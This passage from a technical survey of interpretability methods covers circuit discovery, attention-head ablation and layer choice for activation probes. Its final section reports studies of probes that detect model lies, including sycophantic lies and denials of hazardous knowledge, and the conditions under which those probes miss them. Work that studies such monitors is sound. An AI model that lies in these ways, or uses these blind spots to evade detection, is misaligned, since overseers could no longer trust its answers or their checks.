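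| Method | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | One forward pass per head or edge | Tests each one alone, so misses combinations |
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge | Depends on threshold and metric; tends to drop heads that lower the score |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Wrong where the response is flat or curved |
| EAP-IG | About five times the cost of attribution patching | Smaller errors of the same kind |
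| Learned masks | A training run, with high memory use | Can find apparent circuits in control networks |

Errors in attribution patching can hide an important head. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that, in the IOI task, attribution patching underestimated the effect of L4H11, one of the two previous token heads, by a factor of 4.4. It ranked the head 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

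Most of this error came from how later layers respond to the patch. Zhang and Wang correct it with a second term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. An extra backward pass computes this term without building the whole matrix. The correction moved L4H11 up to 12th place, but it can overshoot when the change is large. For IOI in Pythia-410M, the error rose from 22% to 47%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%. The size of the second term relative to the first indicates which estimates may be unreliable. In GPT-2, correcting only those estimates gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the compute.

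These gradient methods take little enough compute to run on models with billions of parameters, but most of them need matched pairs of prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that such pairs are easy to write for IOI but much harder for natural or multi-step behaviours. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding circuits, includes two methods that need only clean prompts. Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares with EAP-IG, still uses pairs but needs only one backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a signal that keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer.

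### Comparing the methods

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested new methods on their own choice of tasks and metrics. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses four fixed tasks: IOI, arithmetic (addition and subtraction), multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and ARC, a set of school science questions with easy and challenge versions. Its models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

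The circuit track defines faithfulness as a share, where m is the logit difference:

```
faithfulness  =  (m of circuit - m with everything ablated) / (m of full model - m with everything ablated)
```

Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. These are the distances for some of the combinations:

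| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of whole units | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

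EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across both metrics. Exact patching, which the gradient methods only approximate, was best on GPT-2 but far behind on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it suffered because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, and because it tests each edge alone. Nearly all methods did worse on the science questions than on IOI, so we can't infer much about harder tasks from results on the simple one.

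The whole units in the last row score poorly, but the benchmark counts a head as all of its outgoing edges, which makes these circuits large by definition. This penalty matters less when choosing heads in a search for weights, because including a head brings in the same weights however many of its outgoing edges the circuit uses.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. Nikankin and colleagues got the best distance scores, where lower is better, by resampling the prompts and discarding edges whose scores changed sign. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 their method scored 0.01, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, compared with 0.14. Mondorf and colleagues got the best performance ratios by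 averaging the scores of EAP, both forms of EAP-IG and a learned mask.

Their ratio for IOI in GPT-2 was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A circuit that behaved like the full model at every size would score about 1. At 2.43, the circuits' outputs favoured the right name much more strongly than the model's did, so leaving out heads that work against the answer improves the score. This makes the metric useful for finding heads that support a behaviour, but misleading about how the full model produces its output.

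### Models with a known answer

Faithfulness cannot establish that a method found the mechanism the model uses, so to test this researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. Following an earlier project, InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to carry out IOI through a circuit they had designed. They then measured how often each method scored an edge in the circuit above one outside it, where guessing would give 0.5.

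EAP-IG with blended activations did best, scoring 0.81. Plain EAP scored 0.73, and EAP-IG with blended inputs, which did best on natural models, scored 0.71. Exact patching scored 0.28, so it usually ranked the true edges below the others. Even the best method misranked about one pair of edges in five. These scores come from a single artificial model, and circuits that arise in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find.

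Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. It did poorly on both with corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold with zero ablation, perhaps because zero in a compiled model often means that no information is present. Zero has no such meaning in a trained model like GPT-2, so the ablation that works best on a compiled model may not be the right one for a trained one.

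A different kind of control tests whether a method can distinguish two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components in six of the models. For these models, ACDC returned circuits that differed both in structure and in what they could do.

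### How the prompts and the metric change the result

Patching reveals only units that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In the pair at the start of this section, both sentences contain a repeated name. A head that detected only that *some* name occurs twice would give the same output on both, so patching it would have no effect. To find that head, the researcher could replace the second "John" with "Alice", so that no name repeats. Replacing both names but keeping the pattern, as in "Alice and Bob … Bob", would instead pick out heads that carry the identity of the names. Even changes that seem irrelevant can affect the result. ACDC returned circuits with different edges when Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words in a copying task were.

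The choice of metric can bias the results. If a model is choosing between two words, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 lifts the probability of the right word from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 5 to 7 lifts the probability only from 99.3% to 99.9%. A researcher measuring probabilities would therefore judge the same contribution large in the first case and negligible in the second. Accuracy is cruder still, because it doesn't change until the right answer overtakes the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploratory work, but it can produce false positives. In the worked example, the corrupted run starts at −3.5, so a patch that broke the model and left both names equally likely would raise the difference to 0 and appear to restore half the behaviour. Checking each name's logit separately would reveal the error.

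The choice of metric especially affects whether an experiment finds heads that lower the right answer's score. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with the logit difference as the metric, it missed the negative name movers, which are heads of this kind. With KL divergence, which penalises any change in the output, it found them only at very small thresholds.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether the researcher keeps every outgoing edge of each selected unit or only the edges that the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A circuit that passes only with all those edges kept supports a claim about the units, but not about the particular connections between them. Changing a head's weights has the same limit, since altering its W_O changes the head's output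 to every later unit.

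## Which behaviours depend on particular attention heads?

Induction heads continue repeated text with the help of a previous token head in an earlier layer. They were the first attention heads that researchers connected to a broad ability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this mechanism might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text.

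### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. On the second pass, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and its output must raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, the model can't have learned the sequence in training.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss at the 50th token of a text with its loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Early in training the gap was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose abruptly to about 0.4, which means the correct token was typically 1.5 times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models,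 which cannot contain the two-head mechanism behind induction, never gained much in-context learning ability.

Two changes at the same moment may have a common cause. For example, the models might have been learning to combine layers in general. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key before it:

```
new key(j)  =  s · key(j) + (1 - s) · key(j - 1)        s between 0 and 1, learned
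```

A head whose keys also carry information about the previous token can find the token after an earlier *cat* without help from another layer. With this change, even one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Ablations gave more direct evidence, showing that almost all in-context learning in small models without MLPs came from the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models, so their evidence there was correlational.

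Later experiments suggest that larger models have many spare induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit a model gets from seeing a random sequence repeated. The lowest figure came from GPT-2 large, which has 720 heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance after every induction head was ablated, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. A behaviour can therefore depend heavily on a type of head even when removing five heads of that type barely affects it.

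In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training moves its weights within a subspace of only 19 dimensions. They also found that three of these dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head, but no comparable result exists for a full language model.

### Function-vector heads

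"In-context learning" more commonly means picking up a task from examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model can answer "dirty". Copying an earlier token cannot produce this answer, because "dirty" doesn't occur in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced the ability to a small set of heads whose outputs, added together, form a *function vector*. Adding the vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples.

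Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head as a function-vector head, they took three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
3. Insert the average output and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

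In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score did not overlap with the top 2% by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating many induction heads would also remove some function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations but spared any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other role. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed accuracy on example-based tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much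 of the apparent conflict came from the two meanings of "in-context learning".

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar division within a single text. Ablating induction heads did more damage the later a token appeared, while the damage from ablating function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens.

A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt did not observe the reverse. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some heads in three Pythia models respond to the examples but work against the correct answer, much as the negative name movers do in the IOI task.

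Prompt format affects the output of function-vector heads more than it affects which heads matter. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, and found that they were nearly orthogonal. In one test, they added an "antonym" vector while Llama 3.1 70B responded to "salty". The vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because those prompts used bracketed letters as answers. Yet they identified the same heads when they patched activations from one format into the other. A researcher could therefore find the right heads with a single format and still extract a direction that mixes the concept with the format.

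### Ablating heads in random groups

Researchers found induction heads and function-vector heads by starting from hypotheses about a mechanism. Bair and colleagues wanted a search that would work for any skill that can be tested, even if nobody knew how the model performed it. The obvious approach is to ablate each head in turn and rerun the test, which takes 1,024 runs for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. A greedy search permanently removes the head whose ablation lowers the test score most, then tests all the remaining heads again. Choosing five heads this way takes about 5,100 runs.

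*Compressed sensing* is a way to recover a long list of numbers from a few combined measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero. Here the numbers are the effects of ablating each head. To find the heads needed for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Bair and colleagues did the following:

1. Set the outputs of about 2% of the heads (around 20) to zero, and measure accuracy on 100 problems.
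2. Repeat with different sets of heads, 100 times in all.
3. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the list of ablated heads.
4. Ablate the five heads with the most negative effects together, and test the model on the full dataset.

The regression chooses a baseline β and an effect x_j for every head j:

```
predicted accuracy in run i  =  β + sum of x_j over the heads ablated in run i

minimise   (1 / 2M) · sum over runs (actual - predicted)²  +  λ · sum over heads |x_j|
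```

M is the number of runs. With 1,024 unknown effects and 100 runs, many solutions would fit the data equally well. The second term, a Lasso penalty, favours solutions in which most effects are exactly zero. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up.

The choice of sets matters because each head is ablated in only about two runs in 100. If every head had an independent 2% chance of being ablated in each run, about 13% of heads (0.98^100) would never be ablated, and the regression could not detect their effects. Bair and colleagues instead chose sets that ablated each head about equally often.

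These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three runs of the search:

| Skill | Test | Score before | Change after ablating five heads | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GSM8K | 78.5 | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Code | MBPP, short Python problems | 58.4 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Swearing | Swear words produced, as % of the original model's | 100 | −80.0 | −0.5 |
| Rhyming | Custom set of words to rhyme | 65.5 | −18.3 | −2.7 |

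The last column averages four tests of commonsense, reading, science and general knowledge. Ablating five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points, so the choice of heads explains most of the 40.6-point drop. Replacing the five heads' outputs with their means gave a similar drop of 36.3 points, so the use of zeros alone does not explain the effect.

The search was also fast, choosing five heads from 100 evaluations in the run that Bair and colleagues compared with a greedy search. Removing these heads cut GSM8K accuracy by 48.4 points, compared with 55.4 for the greedy choice. The gap was wider for rhyming, where the drops were 34.5 and 59.3 points. This may be because the greedy search retests the heads after each removal, so it can find heads that matter only once others are gone.

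Across six Llama and Qwen models, ablating five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by between 22.8 and 60.5 points. Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise their skills more strongly, but this depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original score. As a share, the GSM8K loss was greater in the smaller Llama models, at 52% for the 8B model, 62% for the 3B and 69% for the 1B. Five heads are also a larger fraction of a smaller model. The Qwen models show no steady trend on either measure.

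### How specific are these heads?

If the heads serve mathematics in general, removing them should also harm performance on other maths tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads found with GSM8K cut accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of plain calculations, by 60.2 points. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the GSM8K heads cut GSM8K accuracy from 32.9% to 10.1% but Arithmetic accuracy only from 51.7% to 49.7%, and a separate search on Arithmetic found five entirely different heads. The GSM8K heads in the smaller model therefore seem to serve some part of solving word problems other than calculation.

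The four general benchmarks have a weakness as controls, because they all ask the model to choose between given answers. They could miss damage to the model's ability to write long answers, which GSM8K and MBPP both require. The Arithmetic result largely removes this concern for maths in the 8B model, since that test doesn't require a long answer. The concern remains for code, because the second code test, HumanEval, also requires the model to write programs. Accuracy on HumanEval fell by 15.9 points.

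The search also returned heads that affect many tasks. Bair and colleagues call these *universal heads* and filter them out of the task lists. These heads appeared in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, usually in the first two layers. Ablating L1H29 alone in Llama 3.1 8B reduced GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 1.2%. The ablated model repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and answered every MBPP problem with the same function for checking prime numbers. Testing only on GSM8K would have ranked L1H29 as the model's most important maths head.

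Even these heads are needed for only some behaviours. The model swore and rhymed about as well without L1H29 as with it. Without L1H31, another head in the group, accuracy fell by 47.8 points on the commonsense test HellaSwag but by only 0.2 points on the general knowledge test MMLU.

For some abilities, the search found only heads with small effects. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ablating the five best candidate heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the three scores by 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points. The knowledge may be spread over many heads or stored mainly in the MLPs, which the search did not ablate.

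In the smaller Llama models, by contrast, removing a single head could lower the WMDP score to roughly the 25% expected from guessing. In the 3B model, removing that head, L0H14, also lowered MMLU to roughly chance, while GSM8K fell by only 1.3 points. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head handles a question format, not hazardous knowledge. That format must be narrower than multiple choice in general, because the score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, did not fall. Without the MMLU comparison, L0H14 would have looked like where the model stores hazardous knowledge.

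### Two heads that fetch numbers

The evidence is much stronger for one or two heads per skill than for the full lists of five heads. Bair and colleagues compared four search methods in Llama 3.1 8B: two greedy searches and two versions of compressed sensing. All four top-five lists for GSM8K included L16H21 and L15H13. The four lists also shared L24H31 for code, L11H2 for swearing and L0H29 for rhyming, but no other heads. Ablating L11H2 alone removed 82% of the swearing.

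Bair and colleagues also measured recall, the share of the top heads from one-at-a-time ablation that compressed sensing found as well. For GSM8K, averaged over three runs, it was:

| Evaluations | Top 2 heads | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Even the top two heads did not appear in every run. Bair and colleagues attribute the low figures to the other heads' small contributions, which make their ranking unstable. Ablating only L16H21 and L15H13 lowered GSM8K accuracy by 35 points.

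Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found both heads with a different method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they used activation patching on prompts such as "226 - 68 =" in Llama3-8B, a model from the same family without instruction tuning. L16H21 attends from the equals sign to the first number, L15H13 to the second, and a third head, L2H2, to the operator. Each head copies the information it attends to into the last position. Agreement between two methods, on different prompts and slightly different models, is better evidence for L16H21 and L15H13 than either result alone. The agreement is only partial, because L2H2 is missing from all of the maths lists that Bair and colleagues give for the 8B model, and their lists for swearing and rhyming include L14H12, which Nikankin and colleagues place in the circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication.

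Results from Nikankin and colleagues also help explain why the maths heads are necessary but not sufficient. In their simpler arithmetic task, six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication, but only with all the MLPs in place and the other heads' outputs set to their averages.

The MLPs compute the answer. An activation probe could not read the answer accurately until layer 16, and from there on the circuit contains only MLPs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. Many have simple effects, such as raising the scores of all the numbers from 150 to 180 when the answer to a subtraction lies in that range. Searching only the weights of L16H21 and L15H13 would therefore show how the model fetches the numbers but not how it subtracts them.

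### Heads that check Sudoku rules

Sudoku requires every row, column and three-by-three box to contain each digit once, so a researcher can state exactly what a head might be tracking. This is much harder for a skill such as coding. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer with eight layers of eight heads on step-by-step solutions. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

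Many heads in the middle layers attended mainly to one row, column or box, or to a group of three. A clear attention pattern does not prove that a head has a useful role. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) showed in a simplified model that heads can develop different patterns by fitting noise when training data is scarce. Kniazev and Fijalkow therefore also examined the heads' outputs. A head lowered the scores for placing a digit in its region if the digit was already there, and raised them if it was missing.

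They then replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages and measured the scores of illegal moves, which repeat a digit already in the region:

| Head | Region | Change in its own region | Change in a comparable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

This is good evidence of specificity, because the control differs from the target only in location. But the evidence covers only three heads, and heads and regions don't match one-to-one. Several heads share some regions, and some heads cover a whole group of three boxes while concentrating on one. Kniazev and Fijalkow also did not report whether removing a head made the model solve fewer puzzles. In a related experiment, the model's preferred move scored 16.8 on average, so raising an illegal move's score by one or two points may not change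 which move the model chooses.

As with arithmetic, MLP neurons perform the last step. When only one digit can go in a cell, the model already ranks it first among the nine digits for that cell in 98.8% of cases before the last MLP. One or two neurons in that MLP then raise the scores of all nine, which makes the model choose that cell. The puzzles always use the same notation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heads would keep their roles in another format.

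### Choosing heads by resemblance to a concept

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, choose heads by comparing vectors, whereas the searches described so far change heads or look at where they attend. They represent a concept as a direction in activation space. For example, they average the model's activations over prompts that involve the concept, and subtract the average for contrasting prompts if there are any. They then calculate the cosine similarity between this vector and each head's output, averaged over the prompts, and select the 3 to 10 heads with the highest scores. This needs only one forward pass per prompt and works for any concept with a set of examples.

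To test the selection, they multiply the chosen heads' outputs by a number s. This is the same as multiplying each head's W_O by s, so it moves the model along a single parameter direction. In Gemma 2 2B, setting s to −1 for the five "French" heads reduced the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Reversing the heads' contribution is a stronger intervention than removing it by ablation, so the result shows that the heads can control the language of the answer, but not that the model needs them to answer in French.

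The heads for other concepts were less specific. After the same change to the "San Francisco" heads, the model listed New York City, London and Chicago when asked for cities in California, so the heads affected more than one city. In an image classifier, reversing three heads could reduce accuracy on a chosen label to zero, but for some labels it also increased errors on others. Su and colleagues suspect that errors increased most for similar objects. They also used the method to find heads that affect whether chat models refuse harmful requests.

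The evidence for "reasoning" heads is weak. Su and colleagues amplified five heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 84.61% to 85.44%, or about 11 more correct answers out of 1,319. They chose the amplification strength by trying several values. The concept vector was an average over 100 GSM8K questions, with no contrasting set subtracted, so it would also contain anything else those questions share, including their format.

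The heads whose outputs most resemble a concept can also differ from the heads that most influence behaviour. Opiełka and colleagues ranked heads in four models by how consistently their outputs grouped prompts by concept across formats, and separately by their effect in activation patching. The two top-ten lists shared one head in Llama 3.1 8B and none in the other three models. Su and colleagues use a different similarity measure, but the result is a reason to ablate heads chosen by similarity before searching their weights for the cause of a behaviour.

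## Which layer should an activation probe read?

To use ablation or patching, a researcher needs a behaviour to score. Some properties, such as whether the model represents a statement as true, may never appear in the output, so researchers look for them with activation probes. Most of these probes read the residual stream, because it contains the sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. The researcher still has to choose which layer to read.

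### Training a probe and running a sweep

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard linear probe. They run a model on labelled true and false statements and record the residual stream after one layer, at the last token, which is the only position that can attend to the whole statement. They then train a vector w to separate the two groups:

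```
probability that the statement is true  =  σ( w · (h - μ) )        σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^-z)
```

Here h is the recorded activation and μ is the average activation over the training statements. Poulis and colleagues call w the truth direction at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, w has 4,096 numbers.

A *layer sweep* trains a separate probe at each layer and compares their scores on new statements. Researchers who skip the sweep usually pick a middle layer, according to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), on the view that the middle of the network holds the richest information. Here is an illustrative sweep of a 32-layer model, tested on 500 statements:

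```
layer        4     8    12    16    20    24    28
accuracy    56%   61%   88%   92%   94%   93%   91%
```

Layer 20 scores highest, but it gets only five more statements right than layer 24, a difference about the size of the random error in either score. The highest of several scores is also partly due to luck, so the researcher should choose the layer using one set of statements and report its accuracy on another.

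A quicker method, which requires no probe training, is to divide the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them at each layer, then pick the layer with the highest ratio. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) chose layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B this way.

Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

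### Why the best-scoring layer may compute nothing relevant

Probe accuracy in the illustrative sweep peaks at layer 20, but most of the rise comes between layers 8 and 12. The residual stream carries earlier layers' outputs forward, so a probe at layer 20 can read information that layer 10 produced.

Accuracy can also keep rising when later layers add no new information about the property. Suppose true statements average +1 along the probe's direction and false ones average −1, with a standard deviation of 0.85 around each average. The probe is then right 88% of the time. If a later layer cancels some of the unrelated variation and reduces the standard deviation to 0.64, accuracy rises to 94%. Later layers may also re-encode the information in a new direction that is easier for a linear probe to read.

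The most accurate layer may therefore only retain what earlier layers formed. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) look instead for the *belief point*, the layer where the average probe score for positive examples rises most in a single step. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

Even the belief point can be far from where the signal originates. Palit and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation that splits their output into *features*, most of which are inactive on any given text. Two features in the first layer accounted for most of the toxicity signal, so a researcher who searched only the weights of layer 22 would miss them. One responds to insults about intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs.

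The same experiments tested whether the model uses what the probe reads. Palit and colleagues compared the features that contribute to the toxicity score with those that contribute to the next-word prediction. Ablating the features that contributed only to the score cut it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted word. The score barely changed when they ablated the features that contributed only to the prediction, but the predicted word changed every time. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where ablating the probe-only features changed the word in 25% of cases. These tests cover only the next word, so the toxicity features could still affect later words.

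### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced *control tasks* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how much of the score could come from memorisation. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure for a part-of-speech probe. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "walk" might become a preposition, then relabels the whole dataset with these labels and trains the same kind of probe on it.

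```
selectivity  =  accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task
```

Selectivity here differs from Quirke's selectivity, which compares how much removing a head damages different tasks. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control may succeed mostly by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

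The control has to account for the shortcut that a probe could take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

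### Causal follow-up tests

High selectivity is evidence that the activations contain the property, but the model may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to change the activations at that layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, which a sweep would have favoured, probes could read the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

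A sweep can also fail to distinguish between layers. In the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, probes scored a perfect 1.000 at every layer, yet *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that the layers were not causally equivalent.

The type of intervention also affects the result. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examined how models represent who performs an action, as in "Mary promised John to leave". Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream changed nothing at any strength, but replacing the whole activation with one from another sentence had an effect concentrated in particular layers. The model may have been using this information along a different direction from the one the probe had learned, so the first result alone does not show that the model didn't use it at the layer tested.

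*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for truthful and deceptive answers. Many of the features that contribute most to a probe's direction had little influence on what the model does.

### How far the best layer moves

Poulis and colleagues swept all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the best depth depends on what makes a statement true. For simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. For arithmetic, and for counting how many of five or six cities are in a given country, probes could read the truth only from much later layers. When the count covered only two cities, probes worked early, as they did for simple facts, probably because the model could check each city separately without keeping a count.

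However, when Poulis and colleagues applied the early probes to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, scoring true statements as false and false ones as true. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would fail in this way. Probes trained the same way on the middle and later layers handled negation well.

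At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a direction that does not reverse explained about 10%. At layer 12, which the variance ratio had selected, each explained about 33%. Layer 12 is therefore part of a transition, and a probe there could easily mix the two directions.

Deception probes are even less consistent. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that accuracy was near chance in early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end, in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Partly on that basis, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared a layer at 20% of the depth of Mistral Small 3.1 24B with one at 66%. They trained linear probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. They also trained fresh probes on each test set, reading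 the activations during a follow-up question. These are the AUROC scores:

| Kind of lie | Transferred probe, 20% depth | Transferred probe, 66% depth | Fresh probe, 20% depth | Fresh probe, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions on hazardous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
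| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Probing a deeper layer improved detection of the first two kinds of lie but made detection of the third much worse. The fresh probe for the third kind improved with depth, so the deeper layer probably held the information and the transferred probe had learned the wrong direction for it. Moustafa and colleagues instead suggest that deeper layers may wash out the surface features that probes rely on. The comparison between the fresh and transferred probes is imperfect because they read different tokens.

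Training data can matter more than the layer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested every fifth layer of Llama 3.3 70B and chose layer 33 of 80 because its probes transferred best between five kinds of truth. Probes at that layer scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on but only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained at the same layer on all the kinds together also worked on sycophantic lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer.

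### Does combining layers help?

If the best layer is uncertain, a researcher can read several. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, trained one probe per layer and averaged their scores before the σ function. They compared this average with the single layer that did best on the training data, using six models and three sets of true and false statements. The table gives AUROC for two of the models:

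| Model | Dataset | Layer chosen most often | Single layer | Average of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HaluEval2 | 28 | 0.824 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TrueFalse | 21 | 0.963 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HELM | 13 | 0.856 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HaluEval2 | 19 | 0.800 | 0.820 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TrueFalse | 19 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HELM | 4 | 0.838 | 0.879 |

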